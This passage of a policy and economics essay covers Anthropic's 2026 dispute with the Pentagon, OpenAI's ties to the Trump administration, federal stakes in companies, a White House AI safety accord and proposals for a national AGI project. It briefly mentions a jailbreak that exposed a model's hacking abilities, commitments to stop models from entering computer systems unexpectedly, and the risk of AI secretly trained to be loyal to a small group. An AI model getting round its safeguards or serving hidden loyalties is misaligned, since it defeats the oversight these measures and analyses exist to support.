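The Pentagon contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's private business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. In February, the company's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion, so the contract's annual share was at most about 0.7%. Harris and Cho found only one other Anthropic contract on the government's public spending website, a State Department award of $18,960.

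By May the run rate had passed $47 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that it had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. Later accounts support this. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. The first two quarters follow from these figures:

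| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | The government's actions |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | Federal ban and both designations |
| April to June | About $11.5 billion | Pentagon ban in force; Fable 5 offline from 12 June |
| July to September | About $17.0 billion | Pentagon ban in force |

Anthropic had revenue of only $2.5 billion in the same nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

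The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers. On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's Pentagon deal. But app downloads probably explain little of the growth, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI in June largely to its early focus on business customers, but warns that the lead could be short-lived.

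Anthropic had given Lin a much worse forecast, saying that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 and half or more of its revenue from defence-related clients. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration.

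The company had a reason to stress the damage in court, but the estimate was not absurd. A $3 billion loss would have been more than a fifth of its February run rate, though only about 4% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The revenue figures cannot show whether the estimate was right, because the full boycott was in force for less than a month before Lin blocked it. They also don't show how much faster the company might have grown without the dispute.

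The conflict did not deter investors for long. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than the $852 billion that OpenAI had reported in March, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. Anthropic's listing in November was the largest on record. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders sold some of these shares, and Anthropic itself was to receive about $79.4 billion (Head Topics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*), almost 400 times the ceiling of the lost contract.

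The shares closed their first day at $97.17. By the next morning, when Michael repeated the Pentagon's accusation on television, they were trading at around $87. AI shares had been volatile for weeks, so it is unclear whether his remarks affected the price.

### What Anthropic never lost

Throughout the dispute Anthropic could still buy computing power, which it needed most. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts its computing commitments to Amazon, Google and SpaceX at about $145 billion in total. The SpaceX agreement became public in May, less than three months after Hegseth forbade military contractors to deal with Anthropic. SpaceX is one of the Pentagon's most important contractors, so the boycott would have ruled out the agreement. In November, alongside the share sale, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a separate $26 billion investment in Anthropic.

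Without Lin's injunction, many of these companies might have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Some would probably have sued or asked the White House for an exemption, and the government might not have enforced the boycott against companies it needed. But if the largest cloud providers had dropped Anthropic, its private customers could not have saved it, because it would have had too little compute to serve them. Anthropic therefore owed its growth partly to a court's protection from the executive, which a Chinese company in conflict with Beijing would be unlikely to get.

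Anthropic had also benefited from the state before the quarrel. It had supplied the government for two years, and American export controls were holding back its Chinese competitors. These advantages were modest, and its American rivals shared most of them, so government favour is unlikely to have put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI or Google.

Unlike SpaceX in 2025, Anthropic was fairly easy for the Pentagon to replace, so its protection came mainly from how little it needed the Pentagon. Mythos also gave it some leverage. According to Freedom Bunker, even Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it was very good at finding and fixing software weaknesses.

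Anthropic always behaved as if it needed at least some relationship with Washington. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company gave national security agencies free help securing critical software. It signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

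## OpenAI, federal shareholdings and the White House accord

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, OpenAI was discussing whether to give the US government a stake in the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has worked with the Trump administration since January 2025, which makes OpenAI a useful comparison with Anthropic. If government favour puts an AI company ahead, OpenAI should have gained something its rivals did not. So far it has mostly gained publicity and access to officials.

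### Who paid for Stargate

On his first full day back in office, President Trump announced Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI. He made the announcement alongside Altman, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle's founder Larry Ellison (Fortune, 2025). Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*.

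Stargate's money was to come from investors and lenders, although the setting made it look like a government programme. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. DataCenter Dynamics, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion and the other two a combined $7 billion. That left $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise, much of it through borrowing. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) adds that SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt.

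State and local governments provided more tangible help. Abilene, Texas, where Stargate has its first site, cut the project's taxes by 85%. Oracle estimates that the city will still receive $30 million a year, according to *Data centers and the local housing market*, a post on the Texas blog Off the Kuff that quotes the radio station KUT. If all of that came from the remaining 15% of the tax, Stargate would be saving $170 million a year. The true saving is probably smaller, because Oracle's figure also seems to count revenue from new workers.

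In November 2026 Texas also permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for Stargate's campus in Shackelford County, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. OpenAI's competitors can get such permits too, and Amazon has a larger project of this kind in the state. The governor-elect has promised to pause new permits, but says she cannot stop data centres that already have theirs.

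The Abilene site now has computing capacity equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the promised $500 billion, with almost half of the four years gone. OpenAI uses the chips, but Oracle owns them. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site, and Microsoft took over the land next door. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that another large site will be ready in late 2028. OpenAI is also leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. That campus would be about twelve times the size of Abilene today.

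OpenAI would probably have built at Abilene without Trump. KUT reported in 2026 that construction there had been under way for more than two years, so it must have started before he took office. His support may have made lenders more confident, but OpenAI's rivals have built just as quickly without a White House launch. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Abilene third, at 824 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946. Another edition of Epoch AI's data lists a higher figure for Colossus 2, but Abilene is still third.

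The federal government has helped SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre more directly than OpenAI's. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, recently connected Colossus 2 to its grid, as Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Elon Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, though the utility did not confirm this.

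### The federal "backstop"

OpenAI came closest to asking for federal money in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI infrastructure. With a government guarantee, lenders accept a lower interest rate because the government repays them if the borrower cannot. If a guarantee cut the rate on $55 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $1.1 billion a year. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the data centres did not earn enough to repay the debt.

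Critics took the remark as a request for a bailout, and Friar withdrew it within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and noted that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace any that failed.

A guarantee for OpenAI alone would have given it an advantage, because its competitors would have had to pay more to borrow. But the government had little reason to offer one. Sacks's answer also shows how OpenAI differs from SpaceX, which NASA could not easily replace.

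### The offer of 5%

Altman also proposed to the administration in early 2025 that the government own part of OpenAI, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. Trump confirmed in early June that he was considering government stakes in AI companies. The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab* reports that this apparently surprised some of their chief executives.

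The size of the proposed stake became public in July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, reports that Altman and other OpenAI executives wanted each leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a public fund. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth in shares and pays dividends to the state government and residents. Altman had discussed public ownership with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress might have to approve any deal.

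OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). That is about $125 for each person in the United States. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get about $5 a year. The payments would become significant only if the companies grew enormously or many more of them joined. Anthropic's 5%, for instance, would have added $75 billion at the price of its November share sale.

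Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock. It would also give the government seats on their boards, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. With that much stock and board seats, the state could influence which models a company built and when it released them, whereas a 5% stake in a passive fund would give it a share of the gains but very little control. The bill has little chance of passing soon, because Republicans, who control Congress until January, are sceptical.

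OpenAI would receive no money for its shares. According to The Irish Times, the company hoped that giving the government a financial interest in its success would help it overcome political obstacles in Washington. That fits Kalash's idea of a stake as political insurance. But if every leading developer gave up the same percentage, OpenAI's competitors would get the same protection. The cost would also be uneven. Unlike OpenAI, Google's parent company would be giving away part of a search and advertising business as well as part of its AI work.

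It is unclear whether any of the others would agree. Anthropic had suggested public or sovereign wealth funds in its policy proposals but had not discussed a government stake with the administration, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

In late September, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalise the frontier labs, and he said no. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November, Mint still described the 5% stake only as something Altman had discussed.

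### What happened at Intel

The Intel deal, which Trump often mentions, began in August 2025, when he called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10% of Intel. He said he had personally suggested the stake to Tan, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

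The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel's common stock and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The previous administration had already promised Intel most of that money as grants for chip factories, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to get anyway. In return, the president became much friendlier to the company.

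By May 2026 the government's stake in Intel was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more", as Malay Mail (2026) reports. In September he claimed that the country had made about $60 billion. On paper, the government has multiplied its money more than fivefold. But demand for AI chips was rising anyway, and investors may have expected the government to help a company that it partly owned, so the higher share price does not show that government ownership made Intel better at making chips.

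The Intel deal is an imperfect model for OpenAI. Intel needed money for its factories, and the government had an obvious reason to want advanced chips made in the United States. OpenAI has no trouble attracting private investors. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The benefit of a similar deal for Altman would be the president's goodwill.

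### Other federal shareholdings and Nvidia

The Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the federal government had acquired stakes during Trump's second term. Earlier administrations also bought shares, but usually during wars or crises and with the approval of Congress, as in the bank rescues of 2008. This time the government has often received shares in exchange for something a company needed. CBS News gives these examples:

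| Company | What the government provided | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Up to $8.9 billion | About 10% of the company |
| MP Materials | $400 million | Preferred stock that converts to common shares, and a warrant |
| Trilogy Metals | $35.6 million | 10% of the company |
| Lithium Americas | Later dates for loan payments | Warrants for 5% of the company |

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. The government has a golden share with veto rights at U.S. Steel. It also agreed to take a stake in GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that competes with Intel for some customers. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, puts that stake at 1%, while CBS News says roughly 2%. Even in chips, the government has backed more than one company.

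Nvidia could be the next company in which the federal government takes a stake. In November 2026 its board dismissed Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, over alleged misconduct. Less than two weeks later, on 23 November, it reversed the dismissal after reported lobbying by the White House. Trump said that keeping Huang was essential to America's lead over China. He told CNBC the same day that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late".

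The White House seems to have influenced who runs Nvidia even though the government owned no shares in the company. A stake would add a financial interest to that influence. Most frontier developers use Nvidia's chips, so helping the company does not automatically favour OpenAI or any other lab. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia has to decide whose orders to fill first. If officials influenced those decisions, they could affect the race between AI companies far more than by owning 5% of each.

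### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that the state is supposed to be a neutral referee, but as an owner it has a stake in one of the teams.

If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing of its competitors, its stake would be worth $70 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If officials then delayed OpenAI's next model over a safety problem and the company's value fell by 10%, the government would lose $7 billion. Delaying a competitor's model would cost the government nothing and might raise the value of its OpenAI shares. Even honest officials might therefore demand stronger evidence before acting against OpenAI than against a competitor.

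Buying from OpenAI would create a weaker conflict of interest. If an agency overpaid the company by $100 million, the government's 5% share of the extra profit would be at most $5 million. The government's financial incentive to favour OpenAI would come mostly from decisions that affected the company's whole value, such as whether it could release a model or build a data centre.

Altman's plan would reduce the government's incentive to favour one lab, because the fund would own 5% of several. If OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. But the government would still have reason to protect these labs from rules that lowered their profits, or from a new competitor that had given it no shares.

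Supporters of federal stakes say they bring benefits the government could not easily get otherwise. The Center for Strategic & International Studies, a research group, says the investments could help secure supplies of metals and technology components, though it also warns of apparent cronyism. Taxpayers who help a company have a fair claim to some of the gains if it succeeds. This argument works well for Intel and the mining companies, which received public money or easier loan terms. It is weaker for OpenAI, which would be donating shares without receiving such help.

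The case for stakes in AI companies rests more on sharing wealth. If AI replaces many workers, most of the income may go to the companies' owners, and a public fund would make citizens owners too. A tax on profits could also share the gains, and it would give officials less reason to care about any one company's share price. But a growing AI company can become extremely valuable long before it has much profit to tax. An independent fund with no voting rights might be a reasonable compromise, although a president who had promised voters dividends would still want the shares to rise.

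The administration built its portfolio without legislation, and some Democrats have already asked for documents about several of the mining deals. They worry that ownership could influence permits and other regulatory decisions. A company that gave the government a stake to please Trump could face an investigation of the deal under a Democratic Congress, which makes the stake less reliable as protection.

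### The delay of GPT-5.6

Good relations with the administration did not exempt OpenAI from scrutiny. In early June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Submission was voluntary, but on 26 June OpenAI announced that it was delaying the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*.

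The same day, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would ease the export controls that had taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Mint reports that the department imposed the controls after officials discovered a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards that could expose Mythos's hacking abilities. So both companies had a leading model held back in June.

The government treated Anthropic more harshly. It gave Anthropic a binding order that shut down models customers were already using, while OpenAI received a request before its full launch. OpenAI's better relations with the government may explain part of this difference, but officials had also found a specific weakness in a model that Anthropic had already released. A company also has more reason to comply with a request when it has just seen a competitor receive an order.

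### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Basu describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. It mentions possible future laws or regulations, so Congress could later turn some of the promises into legal duties.

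Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute with Anthropic. Michael, who still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk, therefore helps coordinate policy towards all the labs.

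The accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of the task force met the six companies. According to a Reuters summary carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the White House said each company had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. Each company must also announce a process for preventing its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and an independent committee of each board is to have met to review compliance.

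These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, but there is no stated penalty for missing them. The companies also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. For competition, it matters more that the same dates apply to all six companies. The accord neither exempts OpenAI for its good relations with the administration nor gives Anthropic extra duties because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

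### Has Washington picked a winner?

On the evidence so far, Washington has not made OpenAI its national champion, and it has done more to punish another company than to promote OpenAI. It has put no known federal money into Stargate and has not guaranteed OpenAI's debts. The 5% plan and the accord both cover OpenAI's competitors. By May, several other companies were also doing classified work for the Pentagon.

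OpenAI's finances do not show a clear benefit either. Anthropic overtook it in valuation in May and later raised far more in its listing than OpenAI was seeking from private investors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI chose to postpone its own listing until, Altman said, it could "make confident safety decisions". Still, if the state had given OpenAI a decisive advantage, OpenAI should not have fallen behind the one company the Pentagon was trying to exclude.

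OpenAI's ties to Washington may be why the government asked it to delay GPT-5.6 instead of ordering it to withdraw the model. But Google has also avoided a public fight with the administration, and there is no report that it offered the government any shares. Avoiding such a fight may therefore be enough protection, and it would cost much less than giving away 5% of the company.

Presidential favour can also change quickly. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs", but on 27 September, two days after the company lost in the D.C. Circuit, he had dinner with Amodei. The next day he told TIME (2026) that he liked Amodei and that his views were "much different" from how the media portrayed them. The dinner gave Anthropic some of the access to the president that OpenAI had spent almost two years cultivating, but it did not end the Pentagon's ban.

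## Proposals for a single national AI project

The White House accord leaves the American AI companies separate and competing. Some people want the government to set up a centralised project instead, which would pool the staff and compute of several firms under one authority. This would be the closest state partnership any AI company has had. It could make the leading company dominant, but in some designs that company would no longer be an independent competitor.

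### Three possible designs

In the simplest design, the government hires one company as its prime contractor, much as it hired DuPont to make plutonium. The company stays private and runs the technical work, while its competitors become subcontractors or get nothing. With public money and first claim on chips, the company would have a good chance of getting far ahead of them. But officials might not choose the company with the best model. The Pentagon, for example, would have been very unlikely to pick Anthropic in 2026, even if it had the best model.

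A prime contractor also gives up some freedom. The US government usually owns no shares in companies such as Lockheed Martin, but it has more control over them than over most businesses, as Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, and posts its own staff at their plants. An AI company with millions of private customers would be less dependent on the government, unless the government restricted what it could sell to those customers.

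A merger would be worse for the leading company. Suppose it is worth $1.5 trillion and joins three rivals worth $1 trillion each. Its shareholders would own a third of the new company, and the rivals' researchers would learn everything that had put it ahead. In return, no other American company could overtake it. The weakest of the four would gain the most, so the government might have to force the leader to join.

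The broadest design is a consortium of companies and allied governments. The allies would contribute money, electricity and parts of the chip supply chain that American companies do not control. The leading firm could keep its other business, but it would have to share its most advanced work with competitors and several governments.

### Two proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a single national AI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked critical infrastructure or officials discovered Chinese spies in the labs. The leading labs would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide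 trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might not take ownership of the labs and could instead work with them as it does with Boeing. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he is an AI investor, so he stood to gain from the boom he predicted.

Aschenbrenner was right that the hacking abilities of AI models would alarm officials. In June 2026 the government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models, and by October the White House had a task force on AI. But the labs have not merged. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have instead sold shares to the public, and Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the frontier labs. The Pentagon has asked for its own AI infrastructure, but the request is far short of trillions of dollars.

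The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* described Stargate as a step towards Aschenbrenner's project, because its planned spending of about $100 billion a year was a share of the economy close to the Manhattan Project's. But Stargate resembled the Manhattan Project only in size, since its money came from investors and lenders.

The slow start does not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, which still has two years to run. He expected the government to seem inactive until it suddenly acted, as it did when COVID-19 arrived. The Manhattan Project also began slowly, with more than two years between Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt and the start of a full-scale effort in December 1941. But Aschenbrenner's definition of a government project is loose enough that a few large defence contracts might count. A real merger by the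 end of 2028 would probably require a shock, such as China stealing a leading model's weights.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024, summarized in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, reports that Congress would allow and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI companies, and the Pentagon would give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders.

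Despite its name, the commission's programme looks more like NASA's contracts with SpaceX than the army's control of plutonium production. The forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* repeats a news report that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The programme's effect on competition would depend on whether every lab got the DX rating or only one.

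Two years later, the US government has done little of this. The Pentagon signed two-year contracts with four AI companies in July 2025, but they were worth at most $800 million in total and were for using AI, not building AGI.

### How much would pooling help?

If four companies with equal amounts of compute merged, they would have four times as much as each had alone. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a single company would need about ten months to reach the same amount (log 4 ÷ log 5 = 0.86 years). The merger would provide this gain only once. Afterwards, the companies' compute would grow no faster than before, and it might grow more slowly because they would no longer have to outspend each other.

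Ten months is probably an overestimate. If the largest company already has 40% of the total, pooling multiplies its compute by only 2.5, which gives a lead of about seven months. Better algorithms also drive progress, and Aschenbrenner credits them with at least half of it in another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. If compute provides the other half, quadrupling it would put the project only about five months ahead. Moving staff to secure buildings and combining incompatible software could use up much of that time. But researchers could also share methods that their companies had kept secret from each other, and this calculation leaves out that gain.

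OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they got all of it, they would have three to five times as much, an increase equal to about nine to twelve months of growth. But the government would have to take chips from every other developer and customer, including those in other countries.

A national project could also buy new chips. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. NASA received 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo Moon programme, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Investing $244 billion a year for three years would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations, around two years earlier than expected. Epoch AI describes this as about 10,000 times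 the compute used for GPT-4, but its own estimate for GPT-4 of 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations implies a multiple closer to 6,000.

A government project with this budget would no longer have far more money than the private sector. Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, about as much as the four big technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, including projects unrelated to AI. The government could still concentrate its chips on one enormous training run, while these companies use theirs for competing models and paying customers.

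### One project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to have less reason to neglect safety, because a company competing with other Western companies may lose its lead if it stops to test its model. But they doubt the difference would be large, because teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down at the same time. They add that competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

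The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety. Estimates of the current lead range from about four to eight months, so an extra five to ten months from pooling could roughly double it. However, Hadshar and Davidson think China might respond by centralising too. If it merged four equal companies, the combined project would also have four times the compute of each one, and the American lead would return to its original size. China might also try to obstruct the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy could slow the project down. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically difficult to pause.

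A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several smaller ones. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to be better at keeping models from terrorists and weaker states than from China. The Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets, and Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs was perhaps its most damaging Soviet spy.

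Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would take over its rivals' resources and leave few outsiders with enough expertise to expose abuses. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since the president can deal with only a limited number of companies. A small group could then use the AI to seize power, or secretly train it to be loyal to them.

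For this reason they tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good. They stress how uncertain this is and list several ways they could be wrong. For example, the government might be unable to secure several labs at once, or regulation might fail to control the race between them. China might lack the chips to compete even if it centralised. The US export rule of November 2026 makes that somewhat more likely.

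Some supporters of centralisation say it will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one company. Hadshar and Davidson reply that this depends on revenue as well as cost. Suppose it costs $200 billion to train AGI and customers will spend $500 billion on it. Two companies could each earn $250 billion and still make a profit. Rising costs may therefore reduce the number of companies without reducing it to one.

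### The case for putting the government in charge

Aschenbrenner has little faith in government efficiency, but he thinks leaving development to private companies would be worse. In his view, no private company can protect a superintelligent model from a determined Chinese effort to steal it. Commercial competition could also rush companies through the most dangerous period of development. They might need to delay a training run by three months because of an ambiguous warning, and he doubts that the ordinary regulatory process would be fast enough for such decisions. He thinks a single project would have time for this caution if it led China by two years, but not if it led by only two months.

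Security is the best of these arguments. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels, on which no company in 2024 reached level three. That level is enough to stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but protection against hostile states requires levels four and five. Employees might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and accept investigations of their finances and private lives. Some sites might exclude foreigners. These rules would make hiring harder and slow research, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless its rivals do too.

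But the government could solve that problem by imposing the same rules on every frontier lab and helping them comply. This would be expensive and difficult, but so would merging the labs. The case for a single project is therefore stronger if the government lacks enough security experts to protect several companies than if it mainly lacks the will to regulate them.

### Belfield's allied partnership

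Belfield would include America's democratic allies in a public-private partnership. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allies share the cost. Its three membership tiers reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and when it gets access. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

His argument for the partnership rests on a comparison with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

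| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they do not show how far apart the options are. He expects an allied project to alarm China less, because the United States could hardly persuade many governments and companies to support a surprise attack in secret. But he ranks the allied project last on feasibility. The US government has also shown limited trust in its allies. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic's new models applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries.

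Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely. The government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the leading companies or take them without fair payment, which would lead to long lawsuits. A partnership that let the companies make money would be more likely to win their cooperation.

The companies would still lose independence over time. The partnership would start with a pilot, in which governments promised to buy the next generation of AI chips and used them to train one frontier model. If the pilot worked, the governments would invest more and bring in the remaining private projects. Chipmakers might then sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and eventually to nobody else. A leading company could refuse to join at first, but later it might have no other way to train its next model.

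### Bostrom's global shareholders

Bostrom would leave AGI to private companies but open them to investors from around the world. In the single-company version of his plan, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" operates under ordinary US law. Foreign governments and citizens can buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares have 10 or 1,000 votes instead of one, which would give more influence to the founders or to countries that accept certain AI rules.

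The US government could help AGI Corp with subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and suspend antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy them. None of the other plans would use the state so openly to make a private company dominant. Bostrom does not say whether one company would be better than several. A monopoly could more easily pause for safety, but competition usually brings lower prices and faster progress.

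In return for its privileges, AGI Corp would accept government regulation, and the US government would promise not to take it over. To make this promise harder to break, the company could put data centres in several other countries, which might seize them if the US government confiscated the company. Bostrom also considers a system that would let a group of foreign governments remotely shut down the company's American data centres. The Pentagon would surely resist this if it depended on the company's AI.

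Bostrom argues that worldwide shareholding would be fairer than a national project. He estimates the Gini coefficient of global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because only 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. The comparison works better for profits than for control, because founders with special shares could outvote millions of ordinary investors, whereas Americans could at least vote out the government running a national project.

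The version of Bostrom's plan with several companies is closer to what already exists. When he wrote his paper in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Anthropic and xAI are now open to ordinary investors, and this part of his plan needed no state partnership. But the threatened boycott of Anthropic shows that investors cannot count on the government to respect a company's independence.

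### Public AI capacity

Researchers at Vanderbilt University have argued for public AI capacity, meaning that the government would build and run some AI systems itself. This would not require the private labs to merge or stop. The Pentagon's planned infrastructure could be a start, though owning data centres is much easier than developing a good model.

A public lab would give the government its own experts and a fallback if a supplier refused its terms. It would also compete with AI companies for chips and researchers, and would probably offer lower salaries. A public model a year behind the best private models could still handle routine government work, but it would be a poor substitute for them in cyber defence.

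### When the company becomes part of the state

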